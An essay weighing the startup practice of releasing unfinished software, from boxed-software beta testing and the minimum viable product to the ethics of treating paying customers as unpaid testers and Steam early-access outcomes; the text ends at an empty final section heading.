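# Releasing unfinished products: startup speed, software quality and customers as unpaid testers

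## How selling unfinished software became normal

Software companies often release a product before it is finished, then fix and extend it while customers use it. Since the 2000s, startups have been advised to release something small, see how people use it, and improve it. Defenders consider early release the cheapest way to learn what customers want. Critics say it lowers quality and turns buyers into testers without paying or warning them.

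David Pogue, who had reviewed consumer technology for 25 years, described this disagreement in *Why We're All Beta Testers Now* (2014). He had run into it a few years earlier while teaching a class at Columbia Business School on why some products become hits and others flop. He told the students about the Storm, the first touch-screen BlackBerry phone, which the company rushed out full of bugs (faults in the program) to catch the 2008 holiday season. Most people never heard of it again. His moral was that a company should never treat its customers as beta testers, who are people outside the company who use an unfinished product to find its faults before general release. Microsoft, for example, runs a beta test when it lets the public try a new version of Windows months before finishing it.

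Three or four students who had spent their summers at software companies raised their hands and told Pogue that software is never really finished. They said that every product ships with known bugs, and that companies fix the big ones in time for version 1.0, start bringing in revenue and fix the rest later.

On the train home, Pogue conceded that they had the facts right and that buggy releases were now the norm. He did not object to Google or Apple giving away unfinished products labeled "beta", but he did object to companies selling such products without telling the buyer. He ended by wondering whether people should give up the idea of a finished program, now that Adobe had replaced its boxed, numbered editions of Photoshop with a subscription.

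### Boxes and downloads

Boxed software shipped with known bugs too. *Crash Test Dummies*, a column published in the magazine *Internet Underground* in 1996, while Netscape was giving out test versions of its Navigator 3.0 browser, describes the old routine. Programmers first built a prototype to attract ideas and perhaps money, then threw it away and wrote the real program. At some point they showed an "alpha" version to people inside the company and a few trusted clients. After a "feature freeze", the programmers only fixed bugs. The company then gave a beta version to favoured customers, who looked for bugs in return for early access or a large discount. Some companies paid their testers, and one tester at MIT won a colour printer for finding the most bugs. After the final "code freeze", the company listed newly reported bugs in the release notes instead of fixing them, because a rushed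 fix could introduce new ones.

Buyers of boxed programs got known faults, but also a list of them, and the company had recruited and rewarded its testers beforehand. The expense of fixing mistakes encouraged this care. A firm that found a serious fault after shipping had to copy new disks, post them, and hope that people installed them. Engineers still have to spend time on a patch, which is a repair to software that customers already have, but delivering it by download to a million people costs little more than delivering it to one. In an early example, Microsoft released Windows XP on 25 October 2001 and posted 18 megabytes of patches on its website the same day, according to *Why Software Is So Bad* (Mann, 2002). Two of the patches addressed important security holes, and one of those two did not work.

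When patches cost less to distribute, companies are also more tempted to put off fixing known defects until after release. Cem Kaner, a computer scientist and lawyer whom Mann interviewed, described "bug deferral meetings" at which companies sorted known defects into those to fix immediately, those to fix later through a patch or a paid upgrade, and those to forget.

In any case, no company could have fixed every fault before release. Watts Humphrey, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied 13,000 programs and found that professional programmers make 100 to 150 errors in every thousand lines of code. He told Mann that almost any round of testing finds fewer than half of the defects. At those rates, Windows NT 4, with its 16 million lines, would have started with about two million errors, most of them too small to have any effect, and four expensive rounds of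 testing would have left at least one in sixteen. Mann puts the remainder at as many as 80,000, though a sixteenth of two million is about 125,000.

Customers notice a product's reliability, though they don't see how many faults its code has. Reliability is how consistently a product does what it should over repeated use under ordinary conditions. A phone that drops one call in a thousand is more reliable than one that drops one in fifty, however many faults each has.

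Complaints about using customers as testers began well before anybody had heard of a lean startup. The Internet Underground columnist asked why a company would hire quality assurance staff when "a volunteer army on the Internet" would test for free, and pointed out that Netscape kept adding major features to betas whose bugs it was supposedly fixing. A year later, a speaker made a similar complaint at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, held in San Diego from 8 to 12 December 1997 (CPS-VO, *ACSAC 1997*). In a slide headed "Wobbly Code", which is still on ACSAC's website, the speaker blamed a "time-to-market crunch" for the bugs that companies knew about when they shipped. The slide says that "beta test has replaced quality assurance", meaning the company's own checking, and ends with "ship it when it mostly works". It gives no figures, so it is evidence of what people in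 the trade were saying, but not of how often companies did this.

### From Linux to the perpetual beta

In May of that same year, Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) had presented early release as a virtue. Raymond, a programmer, used to believe that the most important programs had to be built like cathedrals, by a few gifted people working in isolation, with no beta released until it was ready. Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone may read and alter, changed his mind. Around 1991 its founder, Linus Torvalds, sometimes released a new version of its core more than once a day. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond turned this habit into a rule: "Release early. Release often. And listen to your customers."

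Unlike most customers, these users had volunteered to test the software, and many could read the code and send a fix with their complaint. Those who wanted fewer problems could run the last version labelled "stable" and leave the newest one to people who accepted the risk. Raymond acknowledged that Torvalds was risking unstable code and user burnout, but he thought offering a choice of versions was a good hedge. He noted that most other Linux programmers had not yet copied it.

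Web companies adopted the rule without most of these conditions. In a 2007 journal article, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly told them to treat users as co-developers even if they had no intention of opening up their code. He wrote that "release early and release often" had turned into "the perpetual beta", in which a product gains new features every month, week or day and may carry a "Beta" logo for years. The technology had also changed, because a web service runs on the company's own machines. When the company updates its copy, the next visitor gets the new version without installing anything.

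*Web 2.0 Principles and Best Practices* (Musser and O'Reilly, 2006) reported that eBay was releasing a new version of its service about every two weeks. Yahoo had gone from releasing a new version of its Messenger program every 18 months to releasing four a year, and the photo-sharing site Flickr had made hundreds of small releases in a year and a half. Amazon was running several A/B tests a day on its live site, giving randomly chosen users different versions of a product and comparing the results. Musser and O'Reilly wanted other companies to follow, with users as "real-time testers". But they listed as a misconception the belief that testing by users replaces quality assurance. They thought live users could show a company whether a feature was worth having, but that the perpetual beta was no excuse for poor quality or instability. The speaker in San Diego had complained of the same substitution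 nine years earlier.

Google stretched the term "beta" furthest, keeping it on Gmail for more than five years, until 7 July 2009. By then Gmail had gained chat, video, a phone app and support for 53 languages, according to its product director (Coleman (2009), in *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature*). Users who missed the label could switch it back on in the settings.

Google conceded that it dropped Gmail's beta label more to court business customers than to mark a milestone in development, Vanacore (2009) reported for the Associated Press in *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers*. Those customers were paying $50 per user for a suite that included Gmail. A spokesperson quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Google Apps Gets Serious and Drops Beta Tag* (2009) spoke of "a unique definition of the term beta", which amounted to meeting very high internal standards.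 But a Google product manager admitted, in a remark reprinted by The Next Web, that the company had had no consistent definition. According to Google, more than 1.75 million companies were running on the suite by the time it dropped the label.

Five years later, Pogue would distinguish free products labelled beta from unfinished products sold without telling customers they were unfinished. Google's product fits neither category, because Google charged for it while labelling it beta. A beta label also gives customers very little idea of what to expect when it stays for five years on a service that companies use to run their business.

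### The minimum viable product

Frank Robinson, a consultant in Santa Barbara, California, gave startups their own term for early release, "minimum viable product". SKMurphy's *Frank Robinson’s Minimum Viable Product (MVP) Definition* (2017) reprints his explanation, which dates the term to 2001. Robinson was arguing against teams that boast of adding 800 new features. He defined the minimum viable product as the one with the greatest return for the risk, for both the vendor and the customer. It should be big enough that people adopt it, like it and pay for it, but no bigger. He wrote that a product without the features customers require fails at once, while every extra feature multiplies the combinations that somebody has to design, test and fix. His definition therefore doesn't justify selling a product that doesn't work. Robinson's clients sold expensive products to other companies, and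 one of his rules for meeting buyers was to disclose the product's limitations.

Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who later taught entrepreneurship, published Robinson's *Massacre at IBM* (2012) on his website. In his introduction he credited Robinson with helping companies work out their minimum viable products and pivots since 1984, "long before I even knew what it meant". A pivot is a change in a startup's product, customers or business model after it learns that its first plan does not work. Groupon began as a site for organising activists and pivoted to selling discount coupons. Blank had argued in a 2005 book that startups fail by attending only to the product, and that they should learn about their customers and their problems as early as they can.

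Eric Ries drew on Blank's work and made the MVP famous, first on his blog and then in his 2011 book *The Lean Startup*. Startup Lessons Learned's *Minimum Viable Product* (2009) defines it as the version of a new product with which a team collects the most "validated learning about customers with the least effort". In other words, an MVP is the smallest version of a product that lets a company learn whether customers want it. For example, to test whether people would buy shoes online, the founder of Zappos photographed the stock of local shops, posted the pictures on a website, and bought each pair at full price after somebody had ordered it. Customers received ordinary shoes even though the business behind the website hardly existed.

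Ries warned in the same post that an MVP, despite the name, "is not about creating minimal products". It makes extra work, because the team has to talk to customers or measure what they do. He also refused to put a number on "minimum". His company IMVU spent six months on its first MVP, which he considered an improvement on a previous company that had taken almost five years to launch. But he thought two weeks was far too long to spend on one feature that nobody wanted, since a simple advertisement would have revealed the lack of interest sooner. Nivi (2009), who interviewed him that March, wrote that an MVP is often just an ad on Google, a slide or a web page that a team can put together in a day or a week. Such an MVP has almost nothing that can go wrong, but it may still annoy people. SKMurphy prefers Robinson's stricter version, a real product at a real price, partly because a checkout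 page that is rigged to fail wastes the prospective buyer's time.

Many companies came to use "MVP" in a second sense, as an excuse for a product that barely works. The name made this easy because it mentions a minimum and a product but not learning. The first person to comment on Ries's post already took the MVP to be the smallest set of features that would make people pay, and Nivi's own definition includes getting "money and feedback" from early adopters, the customers who take up a new product before most others do. In a talk that September, summarised in Stanford eCorner's *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009), Ries told founders to expect a product about one-eighth as robust as they would like. He may only have meant that it would lack features, since the rest of the summary is about features, but a founder in a hurry could take this as permission to skip testing.

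In Ries's sense, a release counts as an MVP only if the company is using it to answer a question. BlackBerry's Storm was not an MVP, however unpolished it was, because by Pogue's account the company chose its release date to catch the holiday trade. What happens to a release afterwards also matters. The Project Management Institute describes MVPs as an investment in learning, lower in quality and scale than the end product and usually closer to a prototype, which a team tries out on some of its potential customers. It acknowledges that some MVPs do evolve into the real product.

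When a prototype becomes the product, its shortcuts remain and the company takes on technical debt, the later work that comes from building something quickly instead of well. A startup that types each customer's price directly into the code to meet a launch date will have to find and change every one of those lines when prices change. In the days of boxed software, programmers could avoid this by throwing the prototype away and starting again. By 1996, the Internet Underground columnist thought, companies that took the time to do so were already losing to those that shipped what they had.

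## The case for releasing early

Advocates of early release think the greatest danger to a new company is building something nobody wants. Their argument, which several of them contributed to, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most new products fail because too few people want them.
2. Founders cannot find out whether people want a product by thinking about it, or by asking them.
3. Only real use shows it.
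4. So a company that polishes a product for months before releasing it risks wasting those months.

Paul Graham, a programmer who helped found the startup investor Y Combinator in 2005, wrote in *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn* (April 2006) that he had seen a lot of startups die from releasing too slowly and none from releasing too quickly. In *The 18 Mistakes That Kill Startups* (October 2006), he wrote that startups die, in a sense, of just one mistake, which is failing to make something users want. He blamed slow launches for many of these deaths and thought they had "probably" killed a hundred times more startups than fast launches had.

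Graham is reporting his impressions as an investor, and the one mistake he says kills startups, making a product that users don't want, is so broad that almost any failed company would fit. His list includes having only one founder, choosing a bad location and hiring bad programmers, and he treats nearly everything on it as a way of making that mistake. The case for releasing early also requires that the founders could have discovered the lack of demand before they ran out of money.

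Eric Ries thought his own first startup could have released early. The team believed it had only one chance, so it waited until the product was right. In his 2009 talk at Stanford, he called this approach "perfectly rational", except that a company can spend five years building something customers don't want. But he also distrusted arguments based on anecdotes. In *Good enough never is or is it* (Vator, 2010), he repeated a rumour that Google's founders saw an early prototype of Google Maps and told the nervous team to ship it. He pointed out that plenty of companies had shipped early, or built carefully, and "promptly died" without anybody hearing of them. Researchers have since run trials of startup methods to avoid relying on such anecdotes.

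The claim that people cannot say in advance what they will want has better support. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gives the example of Facebook's photo tagging in *Imperfect is perfect*, an episode of his podcast Masters of Scale. Tagging lets others upload pictures of you, put your name on them and show them to their friends, perhaps before you see them. Hoffman thinks most people would have refused this if someone had described it to them beforehand. They liked it once they had it. Mark Zuckerberg tells him that students at each college complained when Facebook opened to the next one, and soon came around.

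Founders also guess badly about their users. Reddit had almost half a million visitors a month in 2006, and according to Graham the company had no idea who they were. Ries argued that a team that does not know its customers cannot know which improvements they would notice, so it may work hard on a beautiful design for people who would rather have more features.

Founders who build for themselves are in a better position. Graham thinks the best ideas come from founders' own problems. Steve Wozniak wanted a computer, and Hotmail's founders couldn't exchange email at work. When Ries explained the MVP to David Heinemeier Hansson, of the software company 37signals, Heinemeier Hansson found it far too complicated. His advice, in Ries's paraphrase, was to build something awesome that you would love yourself, and ship it. Ries replied that founders still have to decide what to do the day after they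 ship, whether to add or remove features, and whether to charge.

A company that releases a product early can learn from how people use it. Wufoo, a startup that made online forms, released its form-builder before the database underneath it. People could design a form but do nothing with it, yet 83,000 tried it. When Linux users complained that it relied too heavily on Flash, a browser add-on, the company rewrote the software before more of it depended on Flash. In *The Art of Shipping Early and Often*, David Mack (2016) recalls that his startup, which sold design work to businesses, had spent months on a product with no users. It then cut the time it spent on each new attempt from three months to a few hours. The most successful version was a single web page that sent a file and an email address to the founders' inbox.

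Releasing a rough version first can save time by showing which ideas have no market. Suppose that a finished product takes twelve months to build, a rough version takes one, and three ideas out of four have no market. If a hundred teams build the finished product first, they spend 1,200 months in total and produce 25 products that people want, or 48 months per success. If all hundred release a rough version first and only the 25 with a market go on to build the finished product, they spend 100 months and then 300, or 16 months per success, even if they discard every rough version. At these building times, releasing a rough version first saves time on average whenever the chance that nobody wants the product is above one in twelve.

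Ries came to think that even his second company, IMVU, had been too slow. In a passage from *The Lean Startup* that the entrepreneur Derek Sivers reprints, Ries asks whether the company could have learned the same lessons earlier if he had not been so busy adding features and fixing bugs.

Hoffman summed up the argument in one sentence. In an early wording, quoted in Signal v. Noise (2009), founders who review the first version of their website and feel no embarrassment "spent too much time on it". In his podcast, he applies this to any first product. Hoffman (2017) explains in *If There Aren’t Any Typos In This Essay, We Launched Too Late!* that people used to be more cautious because products needed raw materials and distribution was expensive, so they told each other they would get only one chance.

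Some founders took the line as permission to cut corners, and Hoffman objects to this. He says he wrote "embarrassed", not "indicted" or "deeply ashamed", and that a company did launch too soon if its product brings lawsuits, alienates users or burns money for no gain. But he closes the same episode by saying that the opportunity far outweighs "alienating a few users along the way", without saying how many he means. Graham was clearer about bugs. By releasing early he meant releasing something minimal, and he said that users hate bugs but don't seem to mind a small first version if more is coming soon.

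### Build, measure, learn

Ries turned the argument into a procedure called build-measure-learn. In *MVPs and Excellence*, Ries (2015) writes that a team builds a minimum viable product (MVP) to test a specific guess, measures what customers do with it, and learns whether the guess was right or the plan has to change. The team then starts again with the next guess.

Zappos went through the cycle before it had a name. Its founder, Nick Swinmurn, told his story in Fortune (Eng (2012), in *Nick Swinmurn*). He had failed to find a pair of boots at the mall and guessed that people would buy shoes online. His test, the website of photographed shoes, began with the stock of a single shop, Footwear Etc. in Sunnyvale, California. He measured orders, and the few he got were enough to make him want a much larger collection online. Customers then raised the problem of shoes that didn't fit, and the company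 responded with free shipping in both directions.

A few orders could not show how large the market was. About ten venture capital firms turned Swinmurn down, saying that nobody would buy shoes without trying them on. When he met Tony Hsieh, who did invest, he had stronger evidence against this than his orders, because mail-order catalogues already sold one in twenty pairs of shoes in the United States. Anyone could have looked that up without releasing anything, so founders can learn more from existing data than advocates of early release suggest.

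Dropbox, which keeps the same files on all of a person's computers, learned from a video that many people wanted to try its service. In March 2008, about a year after starting the company, Drew Houston posted a screen recording on Digg, where users voted for links they liked. He explained the program in a flat voice, and the file names on screen contained jokes that Digg's users would recognise. Houston (2012) said in *Distribution and Growing Your User Base* that the waiting list for the beta test grew from 5,000 people to 75,000 overnight.

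In terms of the cycle, Dropbox built the video and measured the sign-ups. But Houston tells it as a story about marketing, because the team had been worrying about how to reach enough people. Joining a free waiting list also didn't commit anyone to paying, and Digg's users were probably keener on new software than most people. Dropbox's search ads gave a more discouraging result, costing $500 to $1,000 for each customer who would pay $100.

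Swinmurn's customers received ordinary shoes and Houston's viewers only watched a video, so none of them had to put up with a faulty product. Both cases count against the premise that only real use shows what people want, at least if "use" means using the finished product. An order or a sign-up can be enough to show it, and a company can often get one before it has much to sell.

Blank (2013), in *An MVP is not a Cheaper Product, It's about Smart Learning*, makes a similar point about a Stanford startup that wanted to fly camera drones over farms to show which plants were diseased or short of water. He tells founders to decide what an MVP is for, because it is not always a smaller or cheaper version of the final product. If the team wanted to know whether farmers would pay for the pictures, it could hire a light aircraft, photograph some fields and try to sell the pictures.

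IMVU did expose its customers to a faulty product. It set out to ship a 3D instant-messaging service in six months with almost no money, so it gave up quality. In *Harnessing the Power of Early Adopters*, Ries (2009) admitted that the product was "horribly buggy" and could crash a customer's computer, and that IMVU charged for it anyway. He had worried that it would ruin the company's name, but hardly anybody tried it. The few who paid were buying the product they hoped it would become, and he learned from talking to them constantly. Perhaps he could have learned as much from a demonstration, as Houston did. The argument for early release strongly supports testing demand before a product is finished, but offers much less support for charging for one that crashes.

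### When customers reject the bugs

A buggy release can also mislead a company about demand. Users may leave because the product keeps failing, even though they would have liked a working version, and the company may drop a good idea because of this false negative. Jam's *Bugs vs. product-market fit* points out that when users with a need try a product and leave, founders can't tell from the departure alone whether the idea or the software was at fault. Even users who blame the bugs may be making an excuse. Jam sells a bug-reporting tool, so it benefits when founders worry about bugs, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

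Ries told his Stanford audience that fear of false negatives was one of the main reasons founders avoid MVPs. He said there was "nothing wrong with that reasoning" but wanted them to ship anyway, because customers might love the product without the missing feature, and if they didn't, the company could add it. His advice to make the product one-eighth as big was also about features. According to the transcript published by Stanford eCorner, he told founders to take the product they think is the minimum, cut it in half, and do that twice more.

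His answer works well for missing features, because customers can ask for them by name, but less well for bugs. A customer whose computer crashes may never come back, and the company learns nothing about the idea. But people who keep paying for a program that crashes must want it badly. A buggy MVP is therefore better for confirming an idea than for ruling one out.

Early testing can still be worthwhile overall even if it produces some false negatives. Suppose bugs cause five of the 25 good ideas among the hundred teams to fail. The teams now spend 340 months on 20 successful products, or 17 months per success instead of 16. An investor in all hundred teams might hardly notice the difference, but five teams have given up on products that people wanted. A founder with one idea therefore has more reason than an investor to make sure the first version works.

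Jam and Graham give much the same advice, which is to launch something small quickly and then fix its faults fast. Jam thinks some companies can get away with bugs, for example if customers have no alternative or don't depend on the product. Graham conceded in a footnote that a buggy release can kill a startup that is slow to repair it, but he knew of no startup that had died after launching early with a small, stable product and quickly improving it.

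Even a stable product can put people off for good if it has too few features. Some people who tried version 1.0 of Tower, a program for software developers, were disappointed by missing features. The company had added them all by version 1.5, but some of those people never tried the program again. Mack considers such damage to a company's reputation minor compared with what the company learns. Ries recommends keeping the press away from early releases so that few people see a version that fails.

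### Releasing to a few people

The people who see an early version are mostly early adopters. Jarrell writes in *Beware Your Early Adopters* that they put up with the occasional bug and will make more of an effort, but tend to have different needs from later customers. Their patience makes an early release safer for the company, but also makes the results harder to interpret. If they keep using a program that loses its settings every week, the company learns that they like the idea, but almost nothing about whether an accountant with no interest in software would keep using it. In *You can’t skip over early adopters*, Constable accepts that a young company has to win over these enthusiasts first, and would hold off most marketing until the company is confident that the product suits its market.

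How bad an early version may be also depends on what it is for. Y Combinator's *YC essential startup advice* tells founders to launch even a mediocre product right away, as long as it has a "quantum of utility", meaning enough value to customers to outweigh its problems. A site for sharing holiday photos could pass this test even if it put one picture in a thousand in the wrong album, but a payment service that sent one transfer in a thousand to the wrong account would fail. Because Dropbox was looking after people's files, it changed "launch early, launch often" to "learn early, learn often", according to Startup Marketing's *Dropbox* (2010). The video fits that rule because it put no files at risk.

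Products that can affect health also have to meet a higher minimum standard before release. Kara Goldin told Hoffman that her drinks company, Hint, began selling flavoured water without preservatives while still looking for a way to make it last longer than a few weeks. The company knew that the drink could grow mould and kept checking that it hadn't. Goldin tells the story to encourage founders not to wait for perfection, but her customers were relying on those checks. In 2015 Ries wrote that "minimally viable" does not mean ignoring safety or health concerns. He also said that the approach had worked for makers of healthcare equipment and gas turbines, and suggested that a model or a brochure can serve as the MVP when the sales process is long and complicated.

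Founders who have spent months winning a small group of loyal customers are afraid of losing them by shipping something bad. In *Fucking Ship It Already*, Laura Klein (2012), who writes about designing products for startups, tells them to ship anyway, "just not to everyone at once". She thinks the lowest-risk way is to show people an interactive mockup, which often reveals easy-to-fix problems before anybody has written real code. The next step is a staged release, in which a company gives the product to a few users first and to more as it finds and fixes problems.

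Facebook built its way of working around such releases. Zuckerberg told Hoffman that probably 10,000 versions of the site were running at any moment, and that an engineer could test a change on 10,000 or 50,000 people and see how it affected their behaviour and the company's costs and revenue. By then Facebook had dropped its motto "Move fast and break things", because fixing what it broke took more time than the speed saved.

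A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt and leaves most customers with the version they already trust. Staged releases are much worse at finding rare faults. If a bug affects one user in 10,000, a release to 100 people has about a 1% chance of revealing it, and a release to 10,000 people will miss it more than a third of the time. Missing a rare fault hardly matters for a photo site, but for a payment service that fault may be the expensive one.

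The first few customers still bear the risk for everyone else. Ries suggested in 2015 that a company could choose a few customers for an experiment and promise to pay them a penalty for any fault during it. He accepted that the company might lose money early on, but thought what it learned would be worth the cost.

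## The case that customers do unpaid testing

Pogue thinks that technology companies often treat "paying customers as unpaid beta testers". He likes genuine beta tests and calls them a "win-win", because enthusiasts try a new product early and help to shape it, while the company has thousands of people looking for flaws for free. His criticism is about customers who haven't agreed to test anything and aren't paid. Customers have little to complain about if they agree to an experiment and the company pays them when something breaks, as Ries proposed.

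His complaint amounts to this argument:

1. When the company sold the product, it knew about a fault or could have found it with reasonable testing.
2. It did not tell the buyer.
3. The buyer's use of the product brings the fault to light, which is a service that companies otherwise pay for.
4. The buyer bears the cost of the fault and receives nothing for finding it.
5. So the company has made the buyer a tester without asking and without paying.

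The conclusion combines two complaints, that customers are not paid for testing and that they did not choose to do it. A company can be guilty of just one. If it recruits unpaid volunteers, only the first applies, whereas if it hides a fault and later sends every buyer ten dollars, it has paid them without giving them a choice.

Kaner's account of bug deferral meetings shows that companies sell products with faults they know about, but they also can't find every fault before release. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by the Research Triangle Institute for NIST, acknowledges that even after a lot of testing, developers do not know how a product will perform until people use it in real conditions. If a program crashes only with a printer that nobody at the company has seen, the buyer who discovers this has been unlucky, but the company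 has not taken advantage of her. The argument therefore applies only to known faults and those that a sensible amount of testing would have caught.

In IT World Canada's *Study*, a news story about the findings, the NIST economist Gregory Tassey remarks that customers in hardly any market except software knowingly put up with products that will go wrong. But knowing that software has bugs, as sellers might say everyone does, is not much help to a small firm choosing an accounting program. The firm needs to know that this particular program drops an invoice when two people edit it at once. If the vendor knows and keeps quiet, the firm has no reason to look elsewhere or keep paper copies.

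Companies pay people to find faults in software. NIST estimated that testing and debugging occupied about 302,000 workers in the United States, roughly a quarter of the country's programmers and software engineers.

It is less clear that customers do this work. In *The Crowdsourcing of Software Quality*, Scott Hanselman (2015), who works at Microsoft, accused technology companies of handing quality checks to their customers and using frequent updates as an excuse. The piece drew dozens of comments from other programmers. One reckoned he could report a bug vaguely in three minutes or spend an hour writing exact instructions for reproducing it. Another was happy to click a button that sends an automatic error report, but asked why he should do more: "Am I paid for it?"

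Suppose 1,000 people each lose ten minutes to a crash, and one of them spends an hour writing a proper report. Customers have lost about 167 hours to the fault and done one hour of testing. If the company paid a tester's wage for that hour, the other 167 hours would still be uncompensated. Most of these customers are owed a working product, or some remedy for a broken one, but only a few have done work that deserves a wage.

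### Four users

People who volunteer to test Windows before its release know that it is unfinished. One of Hanselman's readers runs such versions on a computer and a phone, sees early access as a gift, and thinks testers should report bugs in return. Microsoft doesn't pay this reader, but it isn't exploiting someone who wanted the job and is happy with the terms.

Gmail was free during its beta years, and the label showed that Google did not consider it finished, so users had less reason to complain than paying customers. But a free product can still do serious damage, such as losing the only copy of someone's contract, and the word "beta" doesn't indicate how likely that is. Google Docs carried the label for three years, long enough for most people to stop noticing it.

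The buyer of an "early access" game pays for something the shop describes as unfinished, so she has agreed to put up with crashes and missing levels. It is harder to say whether she has agreed to the developer giving up halfway, since she probably paid partly for the game she hoped it would become. If the shop warned her that the game might never be finished, she took that risk knowingly. She may still be angry, but she can't say anyone tricked her into testing it.

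The full argument applies only to buyers whom the company hasn't told that the product is unfinished. Somebody who bought a BlackBerry Storm for Christmas in 2008, for example, paid for a finished phone. If BlackBerry knew about the bugs that Pogue describes, it charged that buyer full price while withholding a fact that could have changed their mind.

### What consent would require

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have used it too little to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, met this definition, but a bridge of a known design does not. He cites a European expert group that worried in 2007 about enrolling citizens in "experiments which are not called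 by name".

An ordinary accounting program is much less novel than Google Glass, so van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment don't automatically apply to it. They are useful here because he asks what an experimenter owes people who never volunteered.

Van de Poel thinks informed consent, the obvious answer, works badly for new technology. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information people need to decide may also not exist yet.

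These obstacles are smaller for most software. A company can usually reach its customers, and one customer's refusal to buy doesn't stop anyone else. The company can't disclose faults it hasn't found, but it can disclose the ones it knows about. Asking for consent is therefore much easier for the maker of a photo app than for the builder of a nuclear power station, where neighbours share the risk whether they agree or not.

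Some people use software that somebody else agreed to. An employee, for example, works with whatever program the employer bought and loses time when it fails. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* extends van de Poel's approach to workplace technology, because people at work also use technology in ways its designers did not expect.

Van de Poel proposes replacing informed consent with sixteen conditions, which he developed from medical research codes such as the Nuremberg Code. Seven limit harm. The experimenters must have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They must watch what happens without invading privacy, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, and scale up deliberately. They must also avoid locking people into the technology or making them less able to cope with surprises. Two more require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division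 of responsibilities.

Four conditions protect people's autonomy: they know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body has approved it, they can influence it, and they can leave. The last three conditions concern justice. Vulnerable people must either be left out of the experiment or receive extra protection or a particular benefit. Hazards and benefits must be shared fairly, and the experimenters must reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

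The hardest of these conditions for a software company to meet is probably that it has no other reasonable way to learn. If a week of testing in its own office would have revealed the lost invoices, the company should not have left customers to discover them. To inform customers, the company would list the serious known faults before taking their money, much as the makers of boxed programs listed late bugs in the release notes. Customers who wanted to leave would be able to get a refund and take their data with them, or go back to the last version that worked.

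Automatic updates make it difficult for customers to stop being testers. One of Hanselman's readers lost several days' productivity when GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released an update that broke something and gave him no way to return to the old version. A customer can buy a stable product and become a tester two years later without doing anything, so consent at the time of purchase doesn't cover the later testing.

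Requiring democratic approval would be absurd for a photo app, but not for self-driving cars. Van de Poel doesn't intend his conditions as a checklist, and he accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of them. He also thinks that informed consent alone usually isn't enough to prevent exploitation. A freelancer who can't afford a reliable program might knowingly accept a bad one for a few dollars less, and then lose a client because of it. Although she consented, she bore most of the cost of the company's decision to save money on testing.

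The four users compare as follows on the conditions that matter most to them:

| | Volunteer tester | Free user of a labelled beta | Early-access buyer | Buyer told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the product is unfinished | Yes | Yes, in vague terms | Yes, if the seller is candid | No |
| Can influence it | Yes, by reporting faults | Sometimes | Yes, while development lasts | Mostly by complaining |
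| Can leave | Usually easily | Yes, unless work depends on it | Yes, but may lose the price | Yes, but may lose the price |
| Gets something for the risk | Early use, sometimes a reward | Free use | Early use, sometimes a discount | Nothing agreed beforehand |

### Early-access games

Video games offer the best evidence of what happens when companies label unfinished products honestly and charge for them. Valve started the early-access programme on Steam, its online game shop, in March 2013. Tom Giardino of Steam recalls in App2Top's *What you need to know when releasing a game in Early Access* that some developers were ready to sell a game but didn't know how to explain to players that they were still working on it. Valve counted 2,897 early-access releases in 2024, slightly over 14% of all new games on Steam, according to WN Hub's *More than half of the games on Steam*.

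Valve's rules come close to several of van de Poel's conditions. According to *Early Access* in the Steamworks Documentation, developers must describe the current state of the game and explain how players can shape it. They may not make specific promises about its future, because customers should be paying for what already exists. If a developer goes more than a year without an update, Steam puts a notice on the game's page. If the developer cancels the game and withdraws it from sale, Valve may offer refunds but doesn't guarantee them.

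Valve also tells developers not to use early access if the game is finished and they only want a last round of bug testing. It advises them to send copies to fans or do more testing themselves. Valve therefore discourages developers from charging people just to find bugs, even though its shop sells thousands of unfinished games.

Buyers pay for what an unfinished product might become, even when warned that it may change. *An empirical study of early access games on the Steam platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examines the failure of Spacebase DF-9, which the studio Double Fine began selling in October 2013. The studio was counting on early sales to pay for the rest of the work, but they didn't cover it. A year later it released a "final" version without many of the planned features, then laid off twelve people and stopped issuing patches. Double Fine had warned buyers that "none of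 these features are set in stone", but players had paid for the game's potential, and 79% of the reviews were negative. Valve tightened its early access rules the month after the final release.

Many other games never reached a full release. The research firm EEDAR found in 2014 that only a quarter of early-access games had reached one, as PC Gamer's *Only 25 percent of Early Access games have made it* reports. Lin and colleagues counted 1,182 early-access games in March 2016, of which 34% had left the programme. Many of the rest were recent, so those figures are weak evidence of how many would eventually finish. How To Market Game's *Should you do Early Access* (2023) later found that 90% of the games that entered in 2016 had never reached version 1.0. Valve then made low-earning games harder to find, and almost half of the games that entered in 2019 and 2020 reached a full release, according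 to App2Top.

The completion rate is only a rough guide to how often developers let buyers down. Project Zomboid had been in early access for ten years by 2023, but its developers had kept updating it throughout. Spacebase DF-9 counts as having left early access.

Developers also have less incentive to finish a product once early buyers have paid. In *What happened to Early Access graduates in 2026 so far?*, Carless (2026) tracked 91 fairly successful games that had left early access that year, after a median of one year and three months. Only 21% earned more in the month after full release than in their first month on sale, when they were still unfinished. Developers who care about their reputation will finish anyway, but buyers can't easily tell which developers those are.

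Few early buyers do much that resembles testing. Lin and colleagues found a median of four forum posts for every hundred owners during early access, against two afterwards. Players' feedback can also be hard to use. A developer interviewed for *Pre-Release Experimentation in Indie Game Development* (2024) valued the feedback from early access but called it "very divided", ranging from enthusiastic to very disappointed. *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* (2026) advises developers not to base major decisions on such feedback alone. How To Market A Game tells developers who only want feedback to run a beta test or release a demo instead, since a failed early-access launch leaves them with angry customers and a game they can't afford to finish.

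### What faults cost users

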